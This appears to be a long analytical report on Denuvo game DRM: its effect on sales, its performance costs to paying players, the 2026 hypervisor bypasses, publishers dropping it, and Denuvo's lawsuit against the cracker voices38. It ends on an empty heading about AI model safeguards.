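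People who love games buy many and pirate many, so comparing pirates with everyone else would make piracy look good for sales even if it did harm. The researchers needed something that makes people pirate more but affects their purchases only through piracy, which economists call an instrumental variable. They used people's attitudes to questionable behaviour unrelated to the internet or entertainment. If people with looser morals pirate more games but are no keener on games, any difference in what they buy should come from the piracy. The researchers admitted that this assumption was open to question.

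The estimate of 24 is also very imprecise. Its standard error is about 22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 lost transactions to 68 additional ones per 100. If there are four pirated copies for each sale, Volckmann's 20% would mean about 6 lost sales per 100 pirated copies, which is well inside that interval. His result would fall just outside it, at 25 lost sales per 100, only if there were about as many pirated copies as sales. Van der Ende and colleagues warned against attaching much significance to their totals, partly because people had trouble remembering how many games they had downloaded.

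One of their more detailed results is harder to reconcile with Volckmann's. Every 100 illegally downloaded or streamed games were associated with a statistically significant 34 additional legal downloads. The researchers suggested that players get hooked on a pirated game and then pay for extra levels or bonuses. But the survey asked about all games together, while Volckmann looked at sales of the cracked game. A player who pirates one game and becomes a fan of the genre may buy three others. Piracy would then help the industry but still hurt the publisher of the first game, which decides whether to buy Denuvo.

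The survey also covered games of every age and price, and its example of a normal German price was €5 to €7, far less than a new blockbuster costs. The study's result for new films may be a closer comparison. Although films are not games, a popular new film has more in common with a Denuvo game in its launch window than a €5 game does. The film result was also the only one the researchers considered robust. They asked people which of 100 recent top films they had seen, and whether legally or illegally, then compared each person's habits from year to year. Someone who watched five films legally and five illegally one year, then ten illegally the next, appeared to have replaced five legal viewings with illegal ones. The study estimated that ten illegal viewings displaced four legal ones, and that the total loss was about 5% of sales.

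ISFE, the European games publishers' trade body, rejected the study, which the firm Ecorys had carried out. Its response, *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018), objected that the estimates were insignificant and that the researchers had not properly consulted publishers. It also argued that they had ignored other reasons why players pay, such as online multiplayer, where using a pirated copy can lead to a permanent ban. The first objection is correct, but it applies equally to any claim that the survey proves harm. As evidence of harm, ISFE cited a 2016 review in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduced producers' revenue. That is good evidence about piracy in general but may be weak evidence about games. Van der Ende and colleagues had found only one earlier survey-based study of games, and it had also reported a positive effect.

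ISFE's members could largely answer how much revenue a delay protects, because they know how many copies they sold each day before and after a crack. ISFE wrote that the industry publishes no estimates of its losses because piracy affects companies so differently, and Denuvo's staff had none to offer either. Publishers keep buying the product, which suggests that their private figures look favourable. It could also mean that executives are willing to pay €200,000 to avoid having to explain a launch-day crack to shareholders.

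### 3DM's year without cracks

3DM stopped cracking games on 8 February 2016 to see how that would affect genuine sales, but the experiment could hardly have worked. Groups elsewhere kept releasing cracks. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Group Suspends New Cracks to Measure Impact on Sales* reports that Bird Sister said 3DM would "actively deal with" foreign cracks posted on its forum. That may have meant removing them, but players could find them on other sites. The games that 3DM had found hardest to crack were also the least useful for the test. *Just Cause 3* was still uncracked when the pause began, so the pause did not deprive anyone of a pirated copy. Its publisher, Square Enix, had just told investors that *Just Cause 3* and *Rise of the Tomb Raider* had made "solid starts", without giving sales figures.

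A week into the pause, 3DM announced that it had cracked the latest version of Denuvo on *Rise of the Tomb Raider* (Parreno, 2016, *3DM States They Have Cracked Denuvo For Rise Of The Tomb Raider*). The announcement did not necessarily mean the pause was over. CPY's full crack of the game followed in August.

Even a year without any cracks would have been hard to interpret. If sales in China had risen, the cause could have been the pause, higher incomes, lower prices on Steam or better games. 3DM would have needed a comparison, such as sales of online games, which its pause did not affect. The group seems never to have published a result.

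### Games bypassed at launch in 2026

There is no sales evidence yet of how much the launch-day bypasses of 2026 cost publishers. *Phantom Blade Zero* drew huge numbers of players despite the bypass, so piracy evidently did not ruin its launch, but the game might have done better without the bypass.

The model can at least put limits on the loss. Suppose that a share *q* of the sales at risk comes from people willing to use a bypass, while the rest wait for an ordinary crack. If the bypass is available on release day and a share *s* of the revenue is still to come when the crack appears, the total loss is

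*d* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*]

*Resident Evil Requiem* had a bypass within hours and a crack after about six weeks. With a *d* of 20% and an *s* of 25%, the loss is 5% of revenue if no pirates would use the bypass, 9.5% if three in ten would, and 20% if all would. On a game that would earn $50 million, these losses are $2.5 million, $4.75 million and $10 million. With a launch-day crack, like that of *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight*, the loss is 20% regardless of how many pirates would use a bypass, because cautious pirates don't have to wait.

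A bypass may reduce revenue by less than the formula suggests, because people willing to take its risks to avoid paying for a game were perhaps never likely customers. The people most tempted to pay when no crack is available may be the cautious ones, and Denuvo still made them wait for a crack of *Requiem*.

Volckmann's method could test this on the games released in the few weeks without launch-day bypasses that followed DenuvOwO's shutdown. The interruption had nothing to do with those games' quality, so somebody could compare their early sales with those of games released just before and after it. But very few games came out in that time, so a difference of 5 or 10% would be hard to tell from chance.

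## What the protection costs paying players

Delaying a crack protects the publisher's revenue, but the protection runs on paying players' computers. Many of these players say that Denuvo slows their games, which its makers deny. Both sides can cite real tests, because Denuvo barely affects performance in some games and may cause obvious problems in others.

### Why protection can slow a game

A processor needs many of its own instructions to carry out one instruction in Denuvo's private language. Processors also get much of their speed from a small, fast memory called a cache and from predicting which way a program will branch. Tech4Gamers' *New Analysis Shows How Denuvo Destroys Performance* says that protected code jumps around in odd patterns, which makes the predictions fail more often and the cache less useful. Tom's Hardware adds that translating code into Denuvo's language can undo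 weeks or even months of a developer's optimisation.

The harm depends on how often the protected functions run. At 60 frames per second (fps), a computer has 16.7 milliseconds to produce each frame. Suppose protection makes one function 0.05 milliseconds slower. If the game calls that function once while loading a level, nobody will notice. If it calls the function 100 times per frame, each frame takes 5 milliseconds longer and the game drops to 46 fps.

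The player's hardware matters too. The processor works out what happens in each frame and the graphics card draws it. They do this largely at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. If the processor needs *c* milliseconds, the protection adds *e*, and the graphics card needs *g*, then roughly

frame time = the larger of (*c* + *e*) and *g*

Suppose *c* is 8 milliseconds and *e* is 1. With a graphics card that takes 12 milliseconds per frame, the game runs at 83 fps with or without protection. With a faster card that takes 6, it runs at 125 fps without protection and 111 with it. Two testers with different graphics cards can therefore correctly report different slowdowns for the same game.

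Average frame rates can also hide the problem. If a 60 fps game freezes for a tenth of a second every ten seconds, the average falls by only 1%, but the player sees the picture stop.

### Two official copies of one game

The fairest test became possible in 2019, when Capcom mistakenly left an unprotected copy of the *Devil May Cry 5* program where the public could download it. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Performance Cost & FPS Loss Tested* compared that file with the protected retail version. Both carried Capcom's digital signature, so no pirate had altered either. The protected file was 475 megabytes, almost four times the size of the unprotected one, which was 128 megabytes.

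On an Intel Core i7-8700K processor at 4.8 GHz with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, both versions ran at about 252 fps, a difference of 0.3%. When the tester slowed the processor in steps, the protected version was 3 to 4% slower than the unprotected one at speeds from about 3.5 GHz down to 1 GHz. With some of the processor's cores switched off, it was 2.7% to 4.1% slower. At higher resolutions, or with a weaker graphics card, there was almost no difference until the processor became what limited the frame rate.

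TechPowerUp concluded that the checks probably run on a timer, or in a part of the game that runs at a fixed speed, instead of once per frame. The figures seem to fit once-per-frame checks better. A check takes about 3.5 times as long at 1 GHz as at 3.5 GHz, so timed checks that reduced performance by 3.5% at the higher speed would reduce it by about 12% at the lower one. Checks that run once per frame slow down along with the rest of the frame's work, so the percentage stays the same, as it did here.

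PC Gamer's *Tested* reports no measurable effect from Denuvo in *Final Fantasy XV*. The tester used a Core i7-5820K and a GTX 1080, chose settings at which the processor limited performance, and restricted the game to as little as one processor thread. But the test compared the finished game with its demo, and saved games did not transfer between them, so the tester had to find the same spots by hand. The two versions may also have differed in ways other than their protection.

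### Before and after removal

Testers seldom get official copies of a game both with and without Denuvo, so they usually wait until the publisher removes it and compare the game before and after. In 2018 the YouTube channel Overlord Gaming did this with seven games, as described in DSOGaming's *Here are seven games benchmarked with and without the Denuvo anti-tamper tech*. *Mad Max*, *Mass Effect: Andromeda* and *Sherlock Holmes: The Devil's Daughter* ran noticeably faster without Denuvo, and *Agents of Mayhem* ran very slightly faster. Performance did not change in *Hitman*, *Abzu* and *Sniper: Ghost Warrior 3*.

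DSOGaming was not surprised by the last three games, which had already pushed its own graphics card, a GTX 980 Ti, to the limit. It was surprised that removing Denuvo barely helped *Agents of Mayhem*, where the processor seemed to be the limit. Perhaps the developers had protected functions that rarely ran.

In late December 2018, Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech compared several games and found significantly higher frame rates and shorter loading times without Denuvo. On the same day, Sam Machkovech of Ars Technica published a detailed review of the evidence and thought the case against Denuvo was growing.

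These comparisons share a weakness. Publishers often remove Denuvo in an update that also changes other things, and testers may be comparing versions many months apart. *Sniper: Ghost Warrior 3* loaded much faster after Denuvo was removed, but DSOGaming's *CI Games completely removes Denuvo from Sniper* leaves open whether the removal or some other optimisation was the cause. Werner, in *New tests show Denuvo's negative impact on performance*, describes more of Overlord Gaming's comparisons and considers the matter fairly clear. But more tests of this kind don't solve the problem, because updates are more likely to speed a game up than to slow it down, so even an average over many games will tend to overstate Denuvo's effect.

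Developers' testimony is harder to dismiss because they can inspect their own games and have little reason to invent faults in games they are still selling. In April 2018 the producer of the fighting game *Tekken 7* said that its DRM was causing performance problems in the PC version.

A cracked game can also serve as the unprotected version, but many cracks leave most of Denuvo's code running and only change the outcome of its checks. An exception is *Assassin's Creed Origins*, where pirates completely removed both Denuvo and VMProtect from one version. DSOGaming's *Assassin's Creed Origins Denuvo vs Denuvo-Free Benchmarks* compared that version with the retail game on a Core i9-9900K and an RTX 2080 Ti, at a low resolution that put the load on the processor. The pirated version stuttered significantly less and loaded faster, but the effects of Denuvo and VMProtect can't be separated in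 this test.

### Resident Evil Village

In July 2021, pirates got a better version of *Resident Evil Village* than paying customers had. Players had complained since the game's release in May that it froze briefly during fights, and Empress's crack came with a note saying that it fixed the freezes.

Richard Leadbetter of Digital Foundry, which specialises in measuring game performance, tested the retail and cracked versions of *Resident Evil Village* on an RTX 3080. In *The stories are true* (2021), he reports that the retail game froze for up to 130 milliseconds when an enemy lunged or recoiled from a shot. Its frame rate dropped from over 100 fps to just over 30 in encounters with the daughters of the villain Lady Dimitrescu. The cracked version had neither problem. Elsewhere the two ran at the same speed, as PC Gamer's *The cracked version of Resident Evil Village runs better, testing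 confirms* points out, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in a comparison of average frame rates.

Capcom had put both Denuvo and its own DRM in Resident Evil Village. According to PC Gamer's *Pirates claim Resident Evil 8 crack fixes performance problems*, Empress credited the crack's better performance to disabling the points where the game called Capcom's DRM. She also wrote in her notes that Capcom's code sat inside the part that Denuvo protected, which made it even slower. As Stanton reported in *Capcom promises patch for Resident Evil Village stuttering issue*, Denuvo replied that it had tested the game on several machines with and without Anti-Tamper and found "no difference in game experience". It declined to comment on Capcom's part.

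If Denuvo's tests were sound, Capcom's code alone caused the freezes, but if Empress was right, Capcom ran its checks too often and Denuvo made each one slower. Testing a version with Capcom's DRM but without Denuvo would show which explanation is correct. Denuvo's statement implies that the company had such a version, but it gave no measurements.

Capcom released a patch 74 days after launch. In the patch notes, the company said it had made adjustments "to optimize the anti-piracy technology", which amounts to admitting that the protection was at fault. Leadbetter found in *Resident Evil Village PC is fixed* that the patched game ran identically to the crack. This also answered a suspicion that the crack was smoother only because it left out some animations. Capcom had adjusted the protection rather than removing it, so the game could evidently have had both protection and smooth fights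 from the start.

### Tests from 2026

In April 2026, voices38 fully cracked *Resident Evil Requiem*, which seemed to offer a test of a current Denuvo version's effect on performance. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil* reports a comparison by the YouTuber ChillyWillMD on a Core i9-13900K and an RTX 3090. The cracked game ran about 5% faster and used 1.5 to 2 gigabytes less video memory and sometimes almost a gigabyte less system memory.

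But ChillyWillMD compared the crack with a bypassed copy, not the retail game. A bypassed copy runs the pirates' hypervisor as well as Denuvo, and buyers don't need the hypervisor. A reader also pointed out that the two copies were different builds of the game. The saving in video memory is another reason for caution, because Denuvo's checks run on the processor and have no obvious need for gigabytes on the graphics card. Even if the measurement is right, Denuvo may not be responsible for the whole difference, because *Requiem* has five kinds of DRM, according to DSOGaming's *Resident Evil Requiem uses five different DRMs on PC*.

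TechRadar's *No, cracked versions of Resident Evil Requiem aren't performing better* concludes the opposite, that pirated copies show no noticeable gain over the retail version. It relies on a Reddit discussion and treats voices38's crack as another bypass that leaves Denuvo in place, whereas Tom's Hardware describes the crack as fully disabling the DRM. The retail game is the right comparison for buyers, but the evidence is thin. *Requiem* at least runs well with its protection. A Tom's Hardware reviewer played it for about eight hours without the stutter found in *Village*.

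The largest measured performance loss of 2026 came from Enigma, the protection that replaced Denuvo in Capcom's 2023 remake of *Resident Evil 4* that February. Alex Battaglia of Digital Foundry compared the two versions on a Ryzen 5 3600, a modest processor, with an RTX 4070 Super. Wccftech's *Updating years old software with new DRM is stupid* reports that the processor could prepare 40% fewer frames with Enigma than with Denuvo. Capcom removed Enigma after 28 days.

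### Irdeto's reply

Denuvo has advertised "zero-impact on the gaming experience". In July 2023 Steeve Huin, who ran Irdeto's video games business, made a slightly weaker claim to Ars Technica. TweakTown's *Denuvo Anti-Tamper DRM creators want to prove it doesn't impact performance* quotes him as seeing "no perceptible impact on gameplay". His claim is compatible with the 3% that TechPowerUp measured, which a player is unlikely to perceive, but not with what the producer of *Tekken 7* said.

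Huin also promised evidence. According to gHacks' *Denuvo wants to publish benchmarks to prove its DRM doesn't affect performance*, Irdeto planned to give journalists two nearly identical versions of a game to compare, one with Denuvo and one without. This would have avoided the main objection to most existing tests, though Irdeto could still have picked a game in which Denuvo performs well.

The plan seems to have achieved little. In February 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Testing CPU scaling in Resident Evil Requiem* said that nobody can measure Denuvo's exact effect on performance without a cracked copy, which suggests that Irdeto was not supplying matching copies with and without the protection. The company had tried a different approach in October 2024, when it opened a public chat server to improve its relations with players. It had to close the server two days later because so many of them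 came to insult it.

### Lockouts and faults

A failed activation is worse than slower frames because it stops the game from running. The Tom's Hardware reviewer had planned to test *Requiem* on about 35 processors, but Denuvo counted each one as a new machine and locked him out for a day after every five. Testing them all would have taken a week, and he didn't have that long before the launch, so he stopped at 13. The activation limit therefore also makes it harder for reviewers to find out how well a protected game runs.

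Few players own 35 processors, but Denuvo does not publish what counts as a new machine. Some users suspect that even installing a new graphics driver counts. Another experienced hardware tester, Jarred Walton, commented under the article that any change in the number of processor cores seems to count, and that he was pretty certain switching back to an earlier processor does too. Players therefore cannot tell in advance which change will use up their fifth activation.

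Other failures came from Denuvo itself. In November 2021, several recent games became temporarily unplayable, reportedly because a domain name that Denuvo owned had expired. Programs use domain names to find servers, so an expired one can cut games off even while the server is running. People who had bought the games could not fix the problem themselves.

The same month, owners of Intel's new Alder Lake processors found that some protected games would not run on them under either Windows 10 or Windows 11. Denuvo reads details of the processor for its fingerprint, and these chips had an unusual mixture of fast and power-saving cores. Blaukovitsch announced in January 2022 that the incompatibility was fixed, about two months after it appeared.

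### When the servers close

If Denuvo's servers shut down for good, players could keep using their stored tickets, but they could not install a game on a new machine or replace a ticket after changing hardware. As computers failed, every working copy would eventually be lost. Tom's Hardware warns that many single-player games could become unusable, even though the games themselves need no server.

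No such shutdown has happened, and a publisher can prevent the loss by removing Denuvo beforehand. But the publisher may have gone out of business by then, or may see no profit in updating a game that hardly sells. Archivists would then depend on cracked copies, the only ones that would last.

### Do players rate protected games lower?

If these drawbacks matter to players, they should lower a game's ratings. *Studie*, a short notice from Rotterdam School of Management about its own research, reports that the research suggested players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. The notice doesn't give the method, the number of games or the size of the effect, so the finding cannot show how much a publisher loses.

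A lower average would not prove that Denuvo was the cause either. Large publishers use it most, and players may dislike their games for other reasons, such as high prices or unfinished releases. Comparing PC and console scores for the same games can help separate these effects, because the console versions do not carry Denuvo Anti-Tamper. Suppose that protected games score 70% on PC and 80% on consoles, while unprotected games score 76% and 81%. The gap is 10 points for protected games and 5 for unprotected ones, so Denuvo would account for about 5 points, provided that nothing else made the PC versions of protected games worse.

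The Enigma episode shows that players leave bad reviews when they notice protection hurting a game's performance. PCGamesN's *Capcom ditches Resident Evil 4 Remake's new, performance-choking DRM* describes a noticeable spike in negative reviews after the change. The game's lifetime score of 95% hardly moved because it already had years of good reviews. A new game has no earlier reviews to offset the bad ones, and its first reviews come in the same weeks in which Denuvo is supposed to justify its fee.

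### Who pays, and for how long

Huin answered the question of fairness by saying that players benefit too, because protected revenue pays for more games. Goebl, the Denuvo director, once said that some games came to PC only because the protection existed. That is a large benefit to players who would otherwise have had to buy a console. Nobody outside the publishers can check how many such games there are, and buyers cannot tell whether a particular game is one of them. Denuvo acknowledged in 2024 that it was "super hard to see, as a gamer, what is the immediate benefit".

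Denuvo also affects players unevenly. Somebody with a fast processor, a stable connection and no plans to upgrade may never notice it. Others lose a day's play to the activation limit, or two months to a fault like the one with Alder Lake. People who download a full crack avoid all of this, while users of a bypass still run Denuvo. Complaints often go to people who did not make the decision to use Denuvo. When players objected to it in *Rime*, the game's developer blamed its publisher, according to Techdirt's *Rime's Denuvo Defeated* (2017).

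The strongest complaint is that publishers keep Denuvo in games long after it has stopped protecting sales. The *Resident Evil 4* remake came out in March 2023, and pirates had it within months, but Capcom kept Denuvo in the game for almost three years (about 150 weeks), according to DSOGaming. If Volckmann is right that a crack costs the publisher almost no revenue after the twelfth week, nearly all of Denuvo's benefit came in the first 8% of that time. Everyone who bought the game later, often at a discount and perhaps for an older computer, still had to activate it online and run the protected code.

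## What publishers do once the protection is broken

After a crack, a publisher can install a newer version of Denuvo, make the game go online more often, remove the protection, or leave it in place, as Capcom did for almost three years. Denuvo can also take the crackers to court. None of this affects the copies that pirates already have. Steam updates its customers' games automatically, but a pirated copy keeps working without the updates, and new pirates can download it as long as somebody shares it.

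A repair is therefore mostly useful for unreleased games. It can also help a game that keeps adding content, because pirates who want the new content need a new crack or bypass. Under the earlier assumptions about sales and piracy, an expansion that would earn $4 million loses $800,000 if pirates get it on its first day, but only $200,000 if a new version of the protection delays them for six weeks. An update that only fixes bugs gives few people a reason to abandon an old pirated copy, so better protection on it earns almost nothing.

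Pirates have kept up with such updates. In August 2026, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced*, the bypass group DenuvOwO reissued its bypasses for three games, including a new edition of *Crimson Desert* and the fighting game *Street Fighter 6*, which keeps gaining characters. Earlier that month, PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert* reported another new bypass for *Crimson Desert*.

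### New versions of Denuvo

Denuvo has sometimes had its next version ready before crackers beat the current one. According to TechPowerUp, the company had already prepared a successor when the group CPY cracked version 4.8 around the beginning of 2018. The cracker Voksi called it 5.0 rather than 4.9 because so much had changed. The fighting game *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite* received the new version in an unannounced update, and TechPowerUp expected upcoming games such as *Dragon Ball FighterZ* to ship with it. With a version in reserve, the next few games don't have to launch with protection that crackers already understand, as *Mass Effect: Andromeda* did.

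Irdeto had no such reserve against the hypervisor bypass. At the end of March 2026, after pirates began releasing games on launch day, its head of communications, Daniel Butschek, promised "updated security versions for games impacted by Hypervisor bypasses". According to PCGamesN, he added that the stronger security would not reduce performance. Irdeto also ruled out giving Denuvo deeper access to the computer.

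These promises are good for players but leave Denuvo's engineers few options. Denuvo could query the processor to check whether a hypervisor is present, as TweakTown suggested, but a game that refused to start whenever it found one would lock out the many paying customers whose Windows runs on Microsoft's hypervisor. So Denuvo has to recognise the pirates' hypervisor specifically, and the pirates can change it whenever Denuvo learns to recognise it.

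The protection showed a first sign of improvement almost at once. TechSpot reported that DenuvOwO needed a few days to bypass *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, compared with hours for other new games. The improvement did not last, and pirates had *Pragmata* in mid-April, a day before its release.

Denuvo had added a defence against hypervisors by the autumn, but it did not stop ARTIFACT from bypassing *Phantom Blade Zero* on its release day, 29 October. The bypass crashed for some players, and PlayGround.ru reported the fixes on 3 November. Some pirates may therefore have waited five days for a working copy. That is less than Irdeto had hoped for, but it matters a little because a game's first week is its most valuable. Measured by the first public bypass, the delay on new games was as short in October as in March.

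The new version may have been more effective against ordinary cracks. *Phantom Blade Zero* went 25 days without one, whereas voices38 cracked *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on launch day in May. Two games are too few to show that Denuvo's changes caused the difference, especially as voices38 spent part of the autumn working on tools instead of cracks.

### Online checks every two weeks

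A bypass is much harder to use against a check that needs a fresh reply from Denuvo's server. In late April 2026, as the last remaining games were bypassed, Tom's Hardware reported that 2K Games and Denuvo had added such a check to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*.

Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* describes a reported online check in which the ticket expires after 14 days and the game will not load until the player goes online to collect a new one, valid for another 14 days. According to Tom's Hardware, a bypass cannot imitate the exchange with the server. A cracker could still remove the code that performs the check, but that takes a full crack.

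The evidence for this is thin. Tom's Hardware quotes no statement from 2K or Irdeto. Video Games Chronicle relies on Tom's Hardware, and Insider Gaming traces the claim to Tom's Hardware and Pirat Nation, an X account that posts piracy news. It is also unclear how widely 2K used the check or how well it worked. The bypasses DenuvOwO reissued in August included one for *WWE 2K26*, another 2K game, so either that game lacked the check or the group had bypassed it.

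If the check does stop bypasses, it could save a publisher a lot at launch. In the earlier example of a $50 million game that crackers break after six weeks, a launch-day bypass that three in ten pirates would use raised the publisher's loss from $2.5 million to $4.75 million. Stopping the bypass would save $2.25 million, but lost sales would outweigh that if the check deterred more than about one buyer in twenty.

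The games 2K reportedly chose were poor candidates by this reasoning. *Midnight Suns* had been out for more than three years, and Volckmann's estimates suggest that a publisher loses almost no revenue to a crack after twelve weeks. Its owners had also bought it when it needed only one activation. 2K may have been testing the check on old games before using it on new ones, but a publisher that cared only about the launch window could include the check at release and remove it in an update three months later.

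Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) criticises the new requirement, which is hardest on players with poor connections and people who travel a lot. The requirement also makes everyone more dependent on Denuvo's servers. If the game renews a ticket only when it expires, and expiry dates are spread evenly, a one-day outage would lock out about one in fourteen of the people who play every day. With permanent tickets, the same outage would mostly affect new installations and changed computers. If the servers closed for good, every legitimate copy with the check would stop working within two weeks, instead of lasting as long as the computer it was installed on.

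Some pirates expected even stricter checks. FitGirl suggested in March that Irdeto might require a new ticket every day. TweakTown thought this would annoy legitimate players and that pirates might still get around it.

### Taking Denuvo out

A publisher's decision to remove Denuvo gives some indication of how much it values the protection. Square Enix often removes it about half a year after release to avoid paying too much for the licence, according to InternetUA. *Final Fantasy XVI* fits that pattern.

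The saving depends on the contract, however. Under Crytek's leaked terms, which set one fee for the first twelve months, a publisher would save nothing by removing Denuvo after six months. Square Enix either has a shorter licence or gains something else, such as goodwill from players who dislike Denuvo.

Even a publisher that saves a monthly fee by removing Denuvo, such as Crytek's €2,000, must think late protection is worth very little. If a game still earns €500,000 a month, Denuvo covers that fee by preventing the loss of just 0.4% of sales. A publisher that removes Denuvo from such a game either expects to lose less than that to piracy or thinks Denuvo puts off at least as many buyers as it gains.

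*Borderlands 4*, published by 2K, seems to have lost Denuvo on 22 October 2026, thirteen months after its release. *Borderlands 4 Appears to Have Quietly Dropped Denuvo* (Schroth, 2026) reports that its main program shrank by about 172 megabytes in an update whose long list of changes did not mention Denuvo. A drop that large usually means the developer has removed Denuvo, but the studio, Gearbox, had not confirmed it. The timing would fit a twelve-month contract like Crytek's. *Borderlands 4* was also the first game for which pirate groups adapted the published bypass method, so by then Denuvo could have stopped only the pirates who refused to use bypasses.

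2K's parent company, Take-Two, also removed Denuvo from the golf game *PGA Tour 2K25* that autumn, according to PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25*. In August, PlayGround.ru reported that *NBA 2K27* had come out without Denuvo, for the first time in several years, and wrote in the headline that Irdeto was losing customers.

*NBA 2K27* is the most informative of these cases because 2K gave up protection in the launch window, when it should be worth most. Only four months earlier, 2K had reportedly tightened the checks on the two previous games in the series. It may have concluded that a launch-day bypass left Denuvo with too little to protect, or that the stricter checks annoyed too many customers. But 2K risked less than the publisher of a single-player adventure would, because the series earns much of its money from online play and in-game purchases, which a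 pirated copy cannot easily offer.

InternetUA predicted in September that publishers might abandon Denuvo in large numbers if Irdeto did not quickly find an answer. *Phantom Blade Zero* and *Dragon Quest Monsters: The Withered World* both launched with Denuvo that autumn, so some publishers have evidently kept paying for it. This is consistent with the licence fee being small compared with a big game's revenue.

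### Denuvo against voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in Northern California, nine days after the cracker released five cracks in one day. The complaint lists 26 games from eleven publishers, including seven from EA. Denuvo asks for damages and for an order forbidding voices38 to break its protection on any game, including future ones. Van der Sar believes this is the first time the company has sued a cracker in an American court.

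Denuvo cannot sue for copyright infringement because it owns none of the 26 games. It relies instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking digital locks and distributing tools that help others break them. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Denuvo argues that the cracks directly hurt its business of selling protection to publishers.

This argument doesn't depend on how many sales the publishers lost. About half of the listed games were at least five years old, so cracking them in 2025 or 2026 probably cost their publishers little. Denuvo can still say that the cracks made its product look worthless to future customers. But its own staff have told those customers since 2014 that crackers eventually defeat every protected game, which makes it harder to tell how much of the damage came from voices38.

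None of the publishers joined the lawsuit. In October, however, the wider industry asked the United States government to list voices38 as a notorious piracy threat, as TorrentFreak reported.

The first people the lawsuit is known to have stopped were the members of DenuvOwO, who were not defendants. On 27 September, news spread that the group had disbanded after releasing bypasses for more than 60 games. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, suggests that the group did not want to take any risks, while voices38 appeared completely relaxed. CS.Rin, the forum where much of the development had taken place, removed links to the group's releases. Distributing a hypervisor made to get past Denuvo was risky because the DMCA's ban on distributing circumvention tools might apply to it.

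### The search for a name

Denuvo knew the cracker voices38 only by that pseudonym. Its complaint named a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles that it believed belonged to voices38. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that the company first asked the three platforms directly for help. Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, said their privacy policies did not allow them to help without legal backing, and Discord did not reply.

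Denuvo then asked the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over information. Its drafts contained 46 requests, ranging from payment histories to every comment voices38 had written on Reddit. On 8 October the judge, Haywood Gilliam, asked why Denuvo needed so much to identify one person and raised a privacy concern. According to *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026), he let the company either justify every request or use a narrow model from another case. Denuvo chose the narrow model and cut the requests to nine, one for each account, covering names, addresses, phone numbers, identity documents and IP addresses. Gilliam approved them on 16 October.

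Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes the answers, which arrived before the 3 November deadline. Discord sent a single page about a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit raised eleven objections, one based on the constitutional protection of free speech, and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for all seven Steam accounts, but each had a different email address, the billing names varied, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

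One Steam account looked more promising. It dated from 13 October 2025, the same day as the Discord account and a day before FitGirl's tally of voices38's cracks begins. Most of its logins came from addresses that Valve associates with Germany, though an address can belong to a service that hides the user's real location. The account's details changed to "Terminated" and "[deleted]" on the day Gilliam approved the subpoenas. Denuvo told the court that this suggested voices38 knew about the lawsuit. There was little doubt about that, since voices38 had written "Everything will continue as normal" on Reddit in September in response to the news.

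In late November Denuvo admitted that it had found neither a name nor an address, and asked for 90 more days. Federal rules normally give a plaintiff 90 days to deliver a complaint to the defendant, and that period would end in mid-December. The company next wants to question email and internet providers, and possibly a private file-sharing site where voices38 distributes cracks. It also hopes to trace the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each release. All of these steps need further permission from the court or legal action abroad.

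Even if voices38 remains anonymous, Denuvo might obtain a default judgment, in which the court rules against a defendant who never responds. Van der Sar expects this would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. But Denuvo would normally first have to show the court that it had delivered the complaint, or at least tried to by some means likely to reach the defendant. New accounts are also easy to open. Voices38's original Reddit account disappeared after the lawsuit began, and the crack of *Phantom Blade Zero* appeared under the name "v0ices38", with a zero.

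Voices38 released nothing for several weeks after the complaint, then released cracks of *Atomfall* and two *Demon Slayer* games in October. A crack of *Phantom Blade Zero*, one of the most popular new games of the season, followed in November. If the lawsuit slowed voices38 at all, the effect wore off within about two months.

### Which response delays the next crack?

Deterring one cracker matters a lot when there are very few. Suppose three people each have a 40% chance of cracking a new game in its launch window. The game's chance of staying uncracked through that window is 0.6^3, or about 22%. If one of them stops, that chance rises to 0.6^2, or 36%. With twenty crackers who each have a 10% chance, losing one raises the game's chance only from 12% to 14%. In practice the crackers are not equal, and losing voices38 would probably help publishers the most.

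The same calculation looks much worse for publishers when applied to bypasses. If three groups each have a 90% chance of bypassing a new game at launch, the game has a 0.1% chance of escaping all of them. If one group disbands, that chance rises only to 1%. This is roughly what happened after DenuvOwO closed, as ARTIFACT was bypassing new games within weeks. Others could still work from MKDev's documentation, and a user of the CS.Rin forum guessed that every DenuvOwO release also contained the bypass's source code.

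A few weeks without launch-day bypasses may still have been valuable. On the earlier assumptions, preventing a bypass of a $50 million game until the crack arrives saves its publisher $2.25 million, so protecting even one such game could justify a lawsuit for the industry. But Denuvo pays for the lawsuit, and its new defence against hypervisors may have caused part of the pause.

An online check at launch is the more promising answer to bypasses because it doesn't depend on who makes them. If it works as Tom's Hardware describes, it forces pirates to wait for a full crack, which only a handful of people can make. Legal pressure on those few would then be more effective than it is while anybody can adapt a bypass. But the check also burdens paying customers, and the only publisher reported to have tried it released its next basketball game without Denuvo.

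## How long safeguards on released AI models last

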